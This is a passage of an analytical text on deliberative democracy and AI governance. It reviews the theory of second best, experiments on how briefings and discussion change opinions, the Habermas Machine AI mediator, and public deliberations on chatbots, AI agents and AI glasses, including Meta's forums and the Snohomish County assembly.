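Estlund's argument draws on the general theory of second best, a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) illustrates it with a small economy. Apples sell for $3 a pound and bananas for $1, and each price equals the cost of producing one more pound. A monopolist charges $3 for a coconut that costs $1.50 to produce. Buyers therefore pay the same for a coconut as for a pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for what it costs to produce that pound.

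If nobody can break up the monopoly, taxing one of the other two goods might be better than leaving both of their prices alone, even though those prices are right. A tax that doubled the price of apples would make apples twice as expensive as coconuts, which matches their relative costs, but it would also make apples too expensive relative to bananas. Whether the tax is an improvement depends on the details of supply and demand, so nobody can tell just by counting the correct prices.

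Lipsey and Lancaster summarized their result by saying that when one condition for the optimum fails, the best remaining option requires departing from all the others. Wiens notes that they proved only that the best remaining option does not necessarily satisfy the other conditions.

Whether meeting only some of the ideal conditions improves a panel depends on how the conditions interact. Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* considers the problem of choosing *x* and *z* to maximize a value *y* = *f*(*x*, *z*). If *f* has the form *g*(*x*) + *h*(*z*), each variable contributes separately, and the best *x* stays the same even when the best *z* is out of reach. If the variables don't contribute separately, the best *x* may change. In the paper's everyday example, a patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should still take the ankle rub if the pharmacy has run out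 of eye drops. But if one pill treats a heart condition and another controls the first pill's debilitating side effects, taking only one of them may be a bad idea, although it is closer to the full prescription than taking neither.

Hammerton and Patra also caution that the theorem applies only to smooth mathematical functions, and nobody has such a function for the quality of a panel. So Lipsey and Lancaster did not prove that improving a panel's briefing can make its verdict worse, though the pills example is enough to show that it might.

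### Good information with unequal speaking time

In a hypothetical panel of 100, 60 members favor the purchase clause before the panel meets. Ten of them favor it only because they believe it will stop thieves from using stolen cards. A good briefing corrects this mistake, and an ideal discussion would end with 50 in favor.

The panel has ten hours for argument. If speaking time is equal, supporters and opponents get five hours each and their persuasive effects cancel out. If it is unequal, the supporters, who happen to be more confident, take eight hours and leave opponents two, a surplus of six hours. Without a good briefing, speakers mostly tell anecdotes, and each surplus hour wins over one person. With a good briefing, they can cite figures and experts, and each surplus hour wins over four.

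| Briefing | Speaking time | Final support | Distance from the ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Unequal | 60 + 6 = 66 | 16 |
| Poor | Equal | 60 | 10 |
| Good | Unequal | 60 − 10 + 24 = 74 | 24 |
| Good | Equal | 60 − 10 = 50 | 0 |

The better briefing brings the result ten points closer to the ideal when speaking time is equal, but increases the distance from 16 points to 24 when speaking time is unequal. It still corrects the mistake about stolen cards, but it also gives better material to the people who do most of the talking. Equalizing speaking time helps with either briefing.

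Each surplus hour could easily win over fewer people than this example assumes, because panelists who have read both sides' arguments may be harder to sway. A good briefing might therefore protect them from a dominant speaker. If each surplus hour won over only half a person on average, final support would be 53, and the briefing would be a clear improvement despite the unequal speaking time. In this example, the briefing does harm only if each surplus hour wins over more than about 2.7 briefed panelists on average.

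### Testing the conditions case by case

A defender of panels can therefore accept the theory of second best and ask for evidence about the particular defect. Hammerton and Patra think reasoning by approximation is often legitimate as a rule of thumb, and works best where the relevant features contribute independently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a more general defense. The best achievable situation may be the one closest to the ideal if we describe situations by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better. This would support giving people an equal chance to speak, which many value for its own sake, but it offers less support for briefing them, which is mainly a means to sound judgment.

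Wiens concludes that people who want to approximate an ideal need to study causes and compare the available options. For panels, the four rows of the invented example could serve as an experimental design. Researchers would randomly assign small groups to a full or thin briefing and to timed or untimed speaking, then compare the results. Experiments on opinion change have already tried to separate some of these influences ("Is it the information or the discussion that changes minds?").

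The main obstacle is that real researchers do not know the ideal result, which the example stipulated. They can still count how many panelists end the weekend with the mistaken belief about stolen cards, and check whether groups tend to adopt the view of whoever spoke longest. If timed and untimed groups reach about the same split on the purchase clause, unequal speaking time probably had little effect. If they differ widely, the organizer should equalize speaking time before paying for a better briefing. Comparing groups will not detect a defect they all share, such as having no one who shops or runs a shop in another country.

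## Is it the information or the discussion that changes minds?

A developer who wants informed opinions on the purchase clause could bring 300 people together for a weekend or, for much less money, send 5,000 users a two-page fact sheet and a questionnaire. If people change their minds mainly because of what they read or hear from experts, the fact sheet may be enough. A panel's verdict would then mostly reflect its briefing, and a different briefing might produce a different verdict. But if people change their minds because they have to discuss the issue with others, a survey with a fact sheet cannot replace a panel.

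### How much opinions change

The first deliberative poll, on crime, was held in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that interviewers questioned 869 British voters, 301 of whom attended. They received a briefing booklet in advance, and over the weekend they spent about five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and politicians.

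On 35 of 52 questions, average answers shifted by more than chance would explain. Most shifts were moderate. For example, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. Participants also learned a lot about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent.

The averages don't show how many individuals changed their answers. Average support for the death penalty hardly changed, yet 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time. This matters for public justification, which concerns each person. If 80 percent of a panel favors the purchase clause both before and after deliberating, the supporters may not be the same people each time. Some of these changes were probably noise, though, since people often answer the same survey question differently on different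 days.

The Manchester poll had no control group of people who did not attend, but a later American event, America in One Room, did. More than 500 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend there discussing five major national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republicans and Democrats who attended moved much closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less. The control group makes it unlikely that the news that month caused these changes. But its members received neither a briefing nor a discussion, so the comparison measures only the effect of the whole event.

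### Taking the weekend apart

Luskin and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. They grouped the Manchester questions into five topics and scored each from 0 to 1. On four topics, participants who got all seven knowledge questions right at the end had moved 7 to 10 percent of the scale further in the sample's overall direction than those who got none right. The views of a participant's small group had less influence. Starting in the group with the highest average rather than the lowest made a difference of about 4 percent of the scale.

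This suggests that learning mattered more than group influence, but the evidence is only a correlation. Attentive people may both learn more and reconsider more. Participants may also have learned the facts from others in their group.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a poll near New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002 that provided better evidence. The 133 participants, from an initial sample of 1,032, discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. All of them received briefing materials on both issues beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and the other half to discuss revenue sharing. Everyone completed the questionnaire at midday, before the halves swapped topics, so each half served as a control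 group for the other.

The morning discussion made a large difference to views on revenue sharing. The researchers used a scale from −1 to 1, on which higher scores meant preferring voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to keeping all revenue local. By midday, the half that had discussed revenue sharing had moved up by 0.31, while the half that had discussed the airport had moved by −0.01. After the two halves swapped topics, the half that had started with the airport moved up by 0.32. Both halves had become less keen on airport expansion by midday, by 0.17 among those who had discussed it and 0.09 among those who had not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Neither half's views on expansion moved much afterward.

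Farrar and colleagues think the difference arose because people had already heard a lot about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. A rule about when an AI agent must ask before paying is probably more like revenue sharing, because few people have discussed it. If so, a panel's discussions could change opinions on the rule considerably.

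Discussion also made the participants' rankings of the options more orderly. Suppose the options for the purchase clause are "always ask," "ask above a set sum" and "never ask," and a third of the panel holds each of these rankings:

- always, set sum, never
- set sum, never, always
- never, always, set sum

Two-thirds then prefer "always" to "set sum," two-thirds prefer "set sum" to "never," and two-thirds prefer "never" to "always." Every option loses to another, so the developer cannot say which one the majority wants. This cycle cannot occur if everyone sees "set sum" as the middle option and nobody ranks it last. Political scientists call such rankings single-peaked, because each person's support declines with distance from a favorite. In New Haven, the share of participants whose rankings of the revenue options were single-peaked along the best-fitting ordering rose from 52 to 80 percent.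 In each half, most of the increase came when that half discussed the issue.

### A video and two days of deliberation in Tanzania

The largest of these experiments to compare information alone with information plus deliberation took place in Tanzania, after the discovery of offshore natural gas. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighborhoods. They randomly selected 702 of them to watch a balanced half-hour video on how the country might use the gas. They then invited 401 of those 702, also chosen at random, to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Some weeks later, interviewers surveyed 93 percent of the original sample again by phone.

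The table shows how far each group's answers differed from those of people in places where nobody received either treatment. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied before the experiment.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
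| Preference for social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |

The video taught people something but had no detectable effect on their opinions. IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?* reports that 62 percent of the control group supported selling gas for revenue instead of using it to subsidize electricity, compared with 65 percent of those who saw only the video and 76 percent of those who deliberated. Deliberation did not bring participants into line with orthodox economic advice on every point, however. After two days of discussion, they still wanted to spend the revenue instead of saving it.

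Sandefur and colleagues attribute the changes to deliberation itself, not to information. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the deliberators seem to have received more information as well as more discussion. They went to Dar es Salaam, where they questioned experts and spent far longer on the subject than people who only watched a video. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two groups' gains in knowledge as statistically indistinguishable, but the estimates, 0.33 and 0.13, look too far apart for that.

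The New Haven experiment has the same weakness, since each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts. On two factual questions about revenue sharing, the half that had discussed it by midday went from 24 to 64 percent correct. The other half had received the same briefing materials but rose only from 27 to 34 percent. Perhaps many of them had not read the materials closely or had forgotten the details. Either way, most people got the information from the session.

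### An Australian jury that changed its mind early

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that members of a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue changed their attitudes more during the information phase than during the formal discussion phase. They think much of this change came from "deliberation within," in which people weigh arguments privately. This is evidence from a single jury, and the information phase came first. If jurors change their minds only once when they study an issue seriously, most of the change will tend to occur in whichever phase comes first.

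Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, defend the role of conversation, drawing on a theory that human reasoning developed for arguing with others. People who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, while someone who disagrees with them challenges their weak reasons. In the later *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer is also more favorable to groups, endorsing the view that humans reason poorly alone but not in groups and offering a way to measure how far citizens reason together.

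The Australian and Tanzanian results conflict less than they seem to, because a jury's information phase is much more demanding than watching a video. Jurors typically hear witnesses, question them and know that they will soon have to discuss the answers. All three studies are consistent with the idea that people reconsider when they work actively with information, and that merely receiving it has little effect. If so, a fact sheet attached to a survey would be a poor substitute for a panel, even if small-group discussion contributed little.

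A developer could test this directly by randomly assigning users to one of three conditions: a fact sheet, a fact sheet plus a live session with experts, or both of these plus small-group discussion. If users in the first two conditions gave the same answers as those in the third, the developer could stop paying for discussions. The developer would need about 350 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent support for the purchase clause, so a panel of 100 would be far too small.

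### Do groups push their members to extremes?

If discussion changes minds, it might change them for bad reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups tend to move toward a more extreme version of what their members already thought. In a group that mostly favors the purchase clause, members will hear more arguments for it than against, and those with doubts may keep quiet to fit in. Sunstein's review of earlier research found this shift toward extremes in many kinds of groups, including juries.

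Luskin and colleagues looked for polarization in Manchester across 20 small groups and five topics, which gave them 100 cases. The group's average moved further from the middle of the scale in 46 cases, and further from the whole sample's starting average in 51. They took this as evidence against polarization, which should have produced figures well above half.

The second count is weaker evidence than it looks. On policing, every group moved toward less support for giving the police more power and resources, so groups that started below the sample's average moved away from it and groups that started above moved toward it. That pattern gives 50 percent whether or not members were also influencing one another. The estimate that group composition made a difference of about 4 percent of the scale is more informative.

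Luskin and three co-authors later ran a much larger test in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using 21 deliberative polls. They looked for homogenization, in which a group's opinions become more alike; polarization, in which its average moves toward the nearer extreme; and domination, in which opinions move toward those of socially advantaged members. None was routine or strong. Esterling, Fung and Lee reached a similar conclusion in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (2019), based on a large American experiment that randomly assigned people to discussion groups. Participants influenced one another, but not in the way Sunstein's theory predicts.

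These results are consistent with Sunstein's warning, which applies mainly to like-minded people talking among themselves. Deliberative polls mix people at random, give them arguments from both sides and do not ask them to agree. An online forum of AI enthusiasts has none of these safeguards. A citizens' assembly has the first two but seeks agreement, so evidence from deliberative polls applies to it less directly.

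Moderators could also influence the outcome. In an earlier study of public meetings about oil revenue in São Tomé and Príncipe, Macartan Humphreys and colleagues found that discussion leaders largely determined the results. The Tanzanian organizers told moderators to keep their opinions to themselves and assigned them to groups at random. The moderators' views had almost no measurable effect on participants' final answers. Sandefur and colleagues also found no sign that participants moved toward the initial views of their group, or of its men or its richer or more educated members, but these last estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence.

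If two days of deliberation changed opinions in Tanzania, it is puzzling that who was in each group seems to have mattered so little. One explanation is that all the groups heard the same experts and followed the same agenda, so they encountered much the same arguments. Another is that people think harder when they expect to explain their views, whoever is listening.

Either explanation would somewhat disappoint a developer who hopes panelists will learn from one another's unusual experiences. The woman whose agent reorders her medication at night might tell her group about it without much changing the panel's overall vote. But the Tanzanian researchers tested the influence of a group's average opinion, so they could have missed the effect of one member with something new to say.

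James Fishkin co-authored most of the studies described so far, and fees from his trademark on "Deliberative Polling" have funded his research center. Random assignment limits how much an author's hopes can influence a result, but more experiments by researchers with no stake in the method would help.

### How long the changes last

The change in the Tanzanian participants' opinions was still detectable after several weeks, when they were back among neighbors who had not attended. The neighbors' views showed no detectable change, so the participants do not seem to have passed on their conclusions.

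The best-known long-term evidence comes from America in One Room. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that about a year after the weekend of deliberation, participants and the control group differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attribute this to an increase in political engagement that the weekend set off.

A person can stay engaged for a year and still return to an earlier opinion on a particular proposal. To check this for the purchase clause, a developer would need to ask the panelists the original question again after they had used agents for some months. If many had changed back, it would not be obvious which answer to count, because they might have forgotten the arguments or learned something from experience that the briefing left out.

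### Discussion through a machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is cheaper than a weekend meeting, and participants engage with one another's opinions only in writing. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. The members see the leading drafts, choose one and write criticisms of it. The system then produces revised drafts, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

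The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and groups ended up less divided than they began. When members disagreed, opinion tended to move toward the majority, but the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. A minority could therefore see its criticisms in the final text even as its members moved toward the majority.

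These experiments add learning what other people think as a third possible influence. Participants did not hear from experts or talk to each other directly, yet some changed their minds. They may have been persuaded by a good argument in the statement, or they may just have noticed which side had more support. Only persuasion by a good argument brings people closer to what they would think if better informed.

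Several of the machine's developers later worked with Iason Gabriel and others on *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers whether such systems could ease what Fishkin calls a trilemma: it is hard to have mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation all at once. They think AI mediation could help, because a machine can process far more contributions than a human mediator can, but they think it first needs further empirical, technical and theoretical work.

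Much depends on how the system combines people's preferences. Suppose it predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly three users would agree with two drafts of the purchase clause:

| Draft | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

A utilitarian rule, which adds up the scores, selects draft A, and so does a majority vote, since two of the three users prefer it. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's score, which Tessler and colleagues call Rawlsian, selects draft B. DeepMind researchers compared rules of both kinds in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The Rawlsian rule is closer to the idea of public justification, because two enthusiasts can't outweigh one person with a serious objection. But it also gives a lot of power to anyone who exaggerates their dislike of a draft, which is one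 reason the later system uses rankings instead of scores.

The original experiments used a language model from 2022. Current models would probably write better statements, but that would not show whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. To test this, researchers could give some groups a statement with its arguments removed, so that members learned only where the majority stood. If those groups changed their views just as much as groups given the full statement, the arguments were not causing the change.

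Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to summarize, translate and moderate large discussions while people make all the judgments. But Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. A developer that used its own model to mediate a panel on AI norms might lose many of the people most likely to object to those norms.

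## What have people concluded after being briefed on AI and discussing it?

Since 2023, companies, universities and public authorities have held at least eight events at which ordinary people learned about AI, discussed it and then gave their opinions. Six were deliberative polls run with help from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. The other two, in Belgium and in Snohomish County, Washington, were closer to citizens' assemblies.

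| Event | Convener | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forum on generative AI | Meta | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| Second forum on generative AI | Meta | 2024 | Samples in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| Citizens' panel on AI | Belgian government | February to April 2024 | 60 in Belgium |
| Deliberation on AI and information integrity | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | March 2024 | 447 in Taiwan |
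| National Deliberation on AI Policies | Stanford | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 from Colorado |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | Stanford and six companies | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States |
| Forum on AI glasses | Meta | November 2025 | 319 in the United States |
| Snohomish County civic assembly | Civic Genius, with the county council's support | May and June 2026 | 29 residents (40 by the organizers' count) |

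Most of the polls took place by video on a platform that Stanford researchers built. Its software manages the speaking queue, prompts people who have not spoken, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Unlike the Habermas Machine, it does not draft a group position.

### Meta's first forum on chatbots

Meta held its first forum on generative AI over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats it as four separate deliberations because the polling firm YouGov recruited each country's sample independently. Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, and a control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without attending.

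Several proposals concerned personal data. The table shows the percentage of participants in favor before and after deliberation.

| A chatbot should use… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past conversations, even without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| past conversations, if it tells the user | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
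| past conversations, if it tells the user, who can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| the user's online activity | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| the user's online activity, with permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |

Participants turned most clearly against chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. By the end, opponents outnumbered supporters in all four countries. The weekend may not have caused all of the shift, because these figures are not adjusted for any change in the control group, which Chang and colleagues analyze separately.

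Adding a condition to a proposal often changed support more than a weekend of deliberation did. After deliberating, 32 percent of German participants wanted chatbots to personalize replies using a person's online activity, but 58 percent did if the person gave permission. Deliberation changed each figure by less than one percentage point. Countries also still differed widely after deliberation, with 83 percent of Brazilian participants supporting personalization with permission.

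Opinion moved less than some of the increases in support suggest. In the United States, support for letting chatbots use past conversations if they tell the user rose by 7 points, but the average rating went from 6.87 to 6.96. Over the same weekend, the share of "don't know" answers fell from 8 to 3 percent, so many of the new supporters probably started with no opinion. Helping them form one is an achievement, but it is easier than persuading opponents.

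One question was how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a machine. By the end, more than 90 percent of participants in each country chose some form of disclosure, but no single option had a majority. The most popular was a notice when the user first registers, which 39 percent chose in the United States and 49 percent in Germany. Support for a notice with every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent in the United States and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain. People could divide over the purchase clause in the same way, agreeing that an agent should check with them but not on how often.

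Participants were also divided on whether chatbots should be allowed to say things some people find offensive. They preferred inoffensive chatbots by default, but 51 percent in Spain and the United States and 42 percent in Germany agreed that any chatbot should be allowed to give offensive replies as long as users know about it.

Majorities in all four countries thought a chatbot should cite the user's local media and national organizations even when these contradict its maker's values. This is awkward for a developer that hopes to put its own values into a constitution. But while 62 percent of Brazilians supported the local media proposal, 77 percent also wanted chatbots to draw perspectives from the country where they were created. At least 39 percent must therefore have approved both. The two proposals will often conflict for a Brazilian who uses an American chatbot, but respondents could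 approve both without resolving the conflict.

Meta published the results and later held more forums. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* quotes Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president for AI policy, as saying that the feedback "helps inform how we innovate". His statement is too general to connect any one result with a change in a product.

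### Do people come to like AI more?

At Meta's second forum on generative AI, in 2024, participants discussed how AI agents should offer proactive, personalized experiences and how agents and users should interact. A later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares the share of participants in each of Meta's forums who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Between the start and end of the 2024 forum, that share rose from 77 to 89 percent in Nigeria, from 76 to 88 percent in Turkey, from 76 to 84 percent in Saudi Arabia and from 71 to 83 percent in India. In South Africa it rose by only one point, to 64 percent.

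The share rose in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025. Participants may have learned about new benefits. They may also have tried the technology, since the share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 percent between the two surveys. Another possibility, discussed in "Who writes the question and the briefing, and how much do they decide?", is that a company's briefing makes its products look good.

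The American figures also show how quickly a considered opinion can become out of date. In 2023, deliberation raised the share with a positive view from 50 to 54 percent. In 2025, a new sample started at 38 percent and ended at 47 percent. (The Stanford report describes the fall between the two final figures as 9.7 points, but its own table gives 7.2.) The starting share fell by about 12 points between the two years, more than the share rose during either weekend. A developer who relied on the 2023 results in 2025 would have been using the considered opinions of a noticeably more optimistic public.

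### AI glasses and permission to record

The 2025 sample came from a Meta forum on glasses with a built-in AI assistant. Participants rated three ways of deciding when the glasses should record their surroundings.

| Proposal | Support before → after | Opposition before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide when to record, without the user | 18 → 16 | 55 → 73 |
| The glasses decide, but interrupt the user to ask permission first | 41 → 46 | 29 → 33 |
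| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 73 → 86 | 9 → 3 |

Support for glasses that decide for themselves barely changed, but opposition rose by 18 points as people who had been neutral or unsure made up their minds.

The middle proposal resembles the purchase clause in that the AI chooses an action and then asks. Fewer than half of participants supported it, even though most wanted control. Its wording may have put some off, since it describes the request as an interruption. Others may have seen no need for a request when the third proposal already gave them full control. Full control is less attractive for a shopping agent, because glasses that record only on command are still useful, while someone who must order every purchase might as well use a website.

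Participants made an exception for accessibility. They thought glasses that work on their own could help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings without constantly having to grant permission. This is close to the objection of the user with limited use of their hands, though participants were discussing a different product. It suggests that a panel can sometimes notice a burden on a small minority even if it does not show up in the overall percentages.

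Participants also considered who should set the rules. For private settings, 84 percent thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses. Eighty percent wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules, up from 63 percent before deliberation. In public, 68 percent favored leaving it to individuals, guided by social norms, and 39 percent favored letting governments decide. The share who wanted no rules in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. Participants apparently wanted less individual control at work and school, where the glasses would affect others in the same institution, but not in public, where they would affect strangers.

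Before the event, participants could question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 57 percent did. This is a modest step toward the individual briefing that Vallier's version of idealization calls for, although the chatbot could not answer questions that the briefing's writers had never considered.

### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

The event most relevant to the purchase clause also took place in November 2025. Stanford's lab convened it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, with advice from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. When they announced it, the organizers said it would help companies anticipate what users want, and so improve "product market fit", as well as build trust and legitimacy. Some of the companies have a direct interest in the answers, since PayPal processes payments and DoorDash delivers things an agent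 might order.

According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring approval before an agent finalizes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently prioritized knowing when they are dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, and wanted agents to ask about it instead of inferring it from location or language.

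These results favor something like the purchase clause, but it is hard to tell how strongly because neither summary gives percentages. "Open to" riskier tasks could describe 55 percent of participants or 90 percent. Meta's page refers readers to a full Stanford report, while Stanford's announcement directs anyone who wants a full briefing to the lab's associate director, Alice Siu. The summaries also omit how much participants changed their minds and whether Indians and Americans differed on approval as much as Germans and Brazilians had differed on personal data.

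Even exact percentages might not settle the main question. Someone who would let an agent handle her money only if it asked first has said what she wants for herself. She may not object if someone else, such as the concert-goer, turns approval off. The forum's result is therefore better evidence for making approval the default than for requiring it of everyone.

Siu announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. As of early December 2026, the lab does not appear to have published results from it or confirmed that it took place. The lab also planned an invitation-only symposium for July on trust in AI and obstacles to adopting it. The symposium's page, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 forum among past industry-wide events.

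### Taiwan, Colorado and Belgium

The events that governments and universities convened were mostly about what the state should require or how it should use AI itself. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes an online event on March 23, 2024, about how AI could help address false information, deepfakes and forged media. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held it with Stanford and an institute at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. One topic was whether to strengthen the large platforms' self-regulation or government oversight of them.

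*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that after deliberating, 85.3 percent of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity and for identifying the risks of generative AI. A similar share, 85.5 percent, supported substantial government fines for platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI. Support for the two proposals fell during deliberation by 3.2 and 4.4 points respectively. Discussion seems to have made a few people more cautious about regulation, but large majorities still supported both proposals. The same year, according to *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, the ministry invited Meta, Google, Microsoft and other AI companies to exchange views.

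In October 2025, Stanford's National Deliberation on AI Policies used proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* links to a final report and the briefing materials, so outsiders can examine what participants read, unlike with some company forums. The deliberation had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

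The Colorado sample is too small for precise estimates. With 52 people, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 7 points for the national sample of 202. The Colorado sample could easily show a 60 percent majority even if the state were evenly divided.

In December, the lab held a symposium on public attitudes toward AI with the Hoover Institution and Pepperdine University's School of Public Policy. The fifty attendees included two members of Congress. Colorado's legislature had passed the law in 2024 but delayed enforcement until June 30, 2026. GovTech reports that a state working group then approved a new framework for changing the disputed rules. The deliberation was therefore about a law that might change before it took effect.

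Belgium held its citizens' panel during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI. They drafted a joint report, which is hard to compare with the percentages from a poll.

### The Snohomish County assembly

In 2025, the radio station KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS reported that local officials in Washington State had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), this reporting helped persuade council members in Snohomish County to support an assembly on how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran it, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and selected a representative group from the people who replied. Each participant received $500.

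Sources disagree about the size of the Snohomish County assembly. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* announced that 40 residents had begun work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* repeats that number. KNKX and Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, counted 29. The voting supports the smaller number, because one proposal received 79 percent, which fits 23 votes out of 29 but is impossible with 40 voters.

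Over three weekends, participants questioned experts in technology, law and government, and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including license plate cameras and software that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers. Some were annoyed to find that the county had already made so many decisions. Participants also acted out scenes, such as a call about a heart attack to an automated system that did not detect the urgency. They then posted draft proposals on the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15 percent, and others thought 5 percent was a better limit.

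Participants voted anonymously by phone on more than 50 proposals and approved the 35 that received at least 80 percent of the vote. They said the county should ensure that humans always make final decisions, disclose when staff use AI to answer emails, tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system, and give them legal recourse if their data leaks. The group also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

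A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79 percent of the vote. If all 29 people voted, it failed by one vote. The final report lists it under "broad support," a category for proposals that won a majority but missed the threshold. The 35 approved recommendations alone do not show how many participants shared this concern about jobs.

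Some participants reported changing their minds. Hillary Moralez, who called herself a bit of a Luddite, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see uses for AI in services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted the county to make the most of AI, began to think more about its social effects. These accounts suggest that both skeptics and enthusiasts shifted, but two people are too few to show how the whole group's views changed. FIDE North America advised on the design and was also to evaluate the process, though an evaluation by someone with no part in the design would be more convincing.

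Some participants objected to the limits of the question. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, said facilitators kept cutting off discussion of the environmental effects of data centers. She and several others wrote recommendations on the subject in their free time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them to the report as an appendix.

The assembly presented its report to the county council on July 8, 2026, and the council recognized its work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Council member Jared Mead had said he hoped to pass as many of the recommendations as possible, though probably not all, and would be disappointed if the council just filed them away. The council does not appear to have enacted any of them by early December.

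### Where the panels agree

The clearest agreement is that people should know when they are dealing with AI. Participants supported this in Meta's chatbot forum, the Industry-Wide Forum and Snohomish County. Meta's forums and the Industry-Wide Forum shared a research team, a platform and at least one corporate sponsor, so a shared design feature could explain their similar results. The Snohomish assembly is a useful check on this because it had different organizers and a different format, and its members wrote the proposals themselves.

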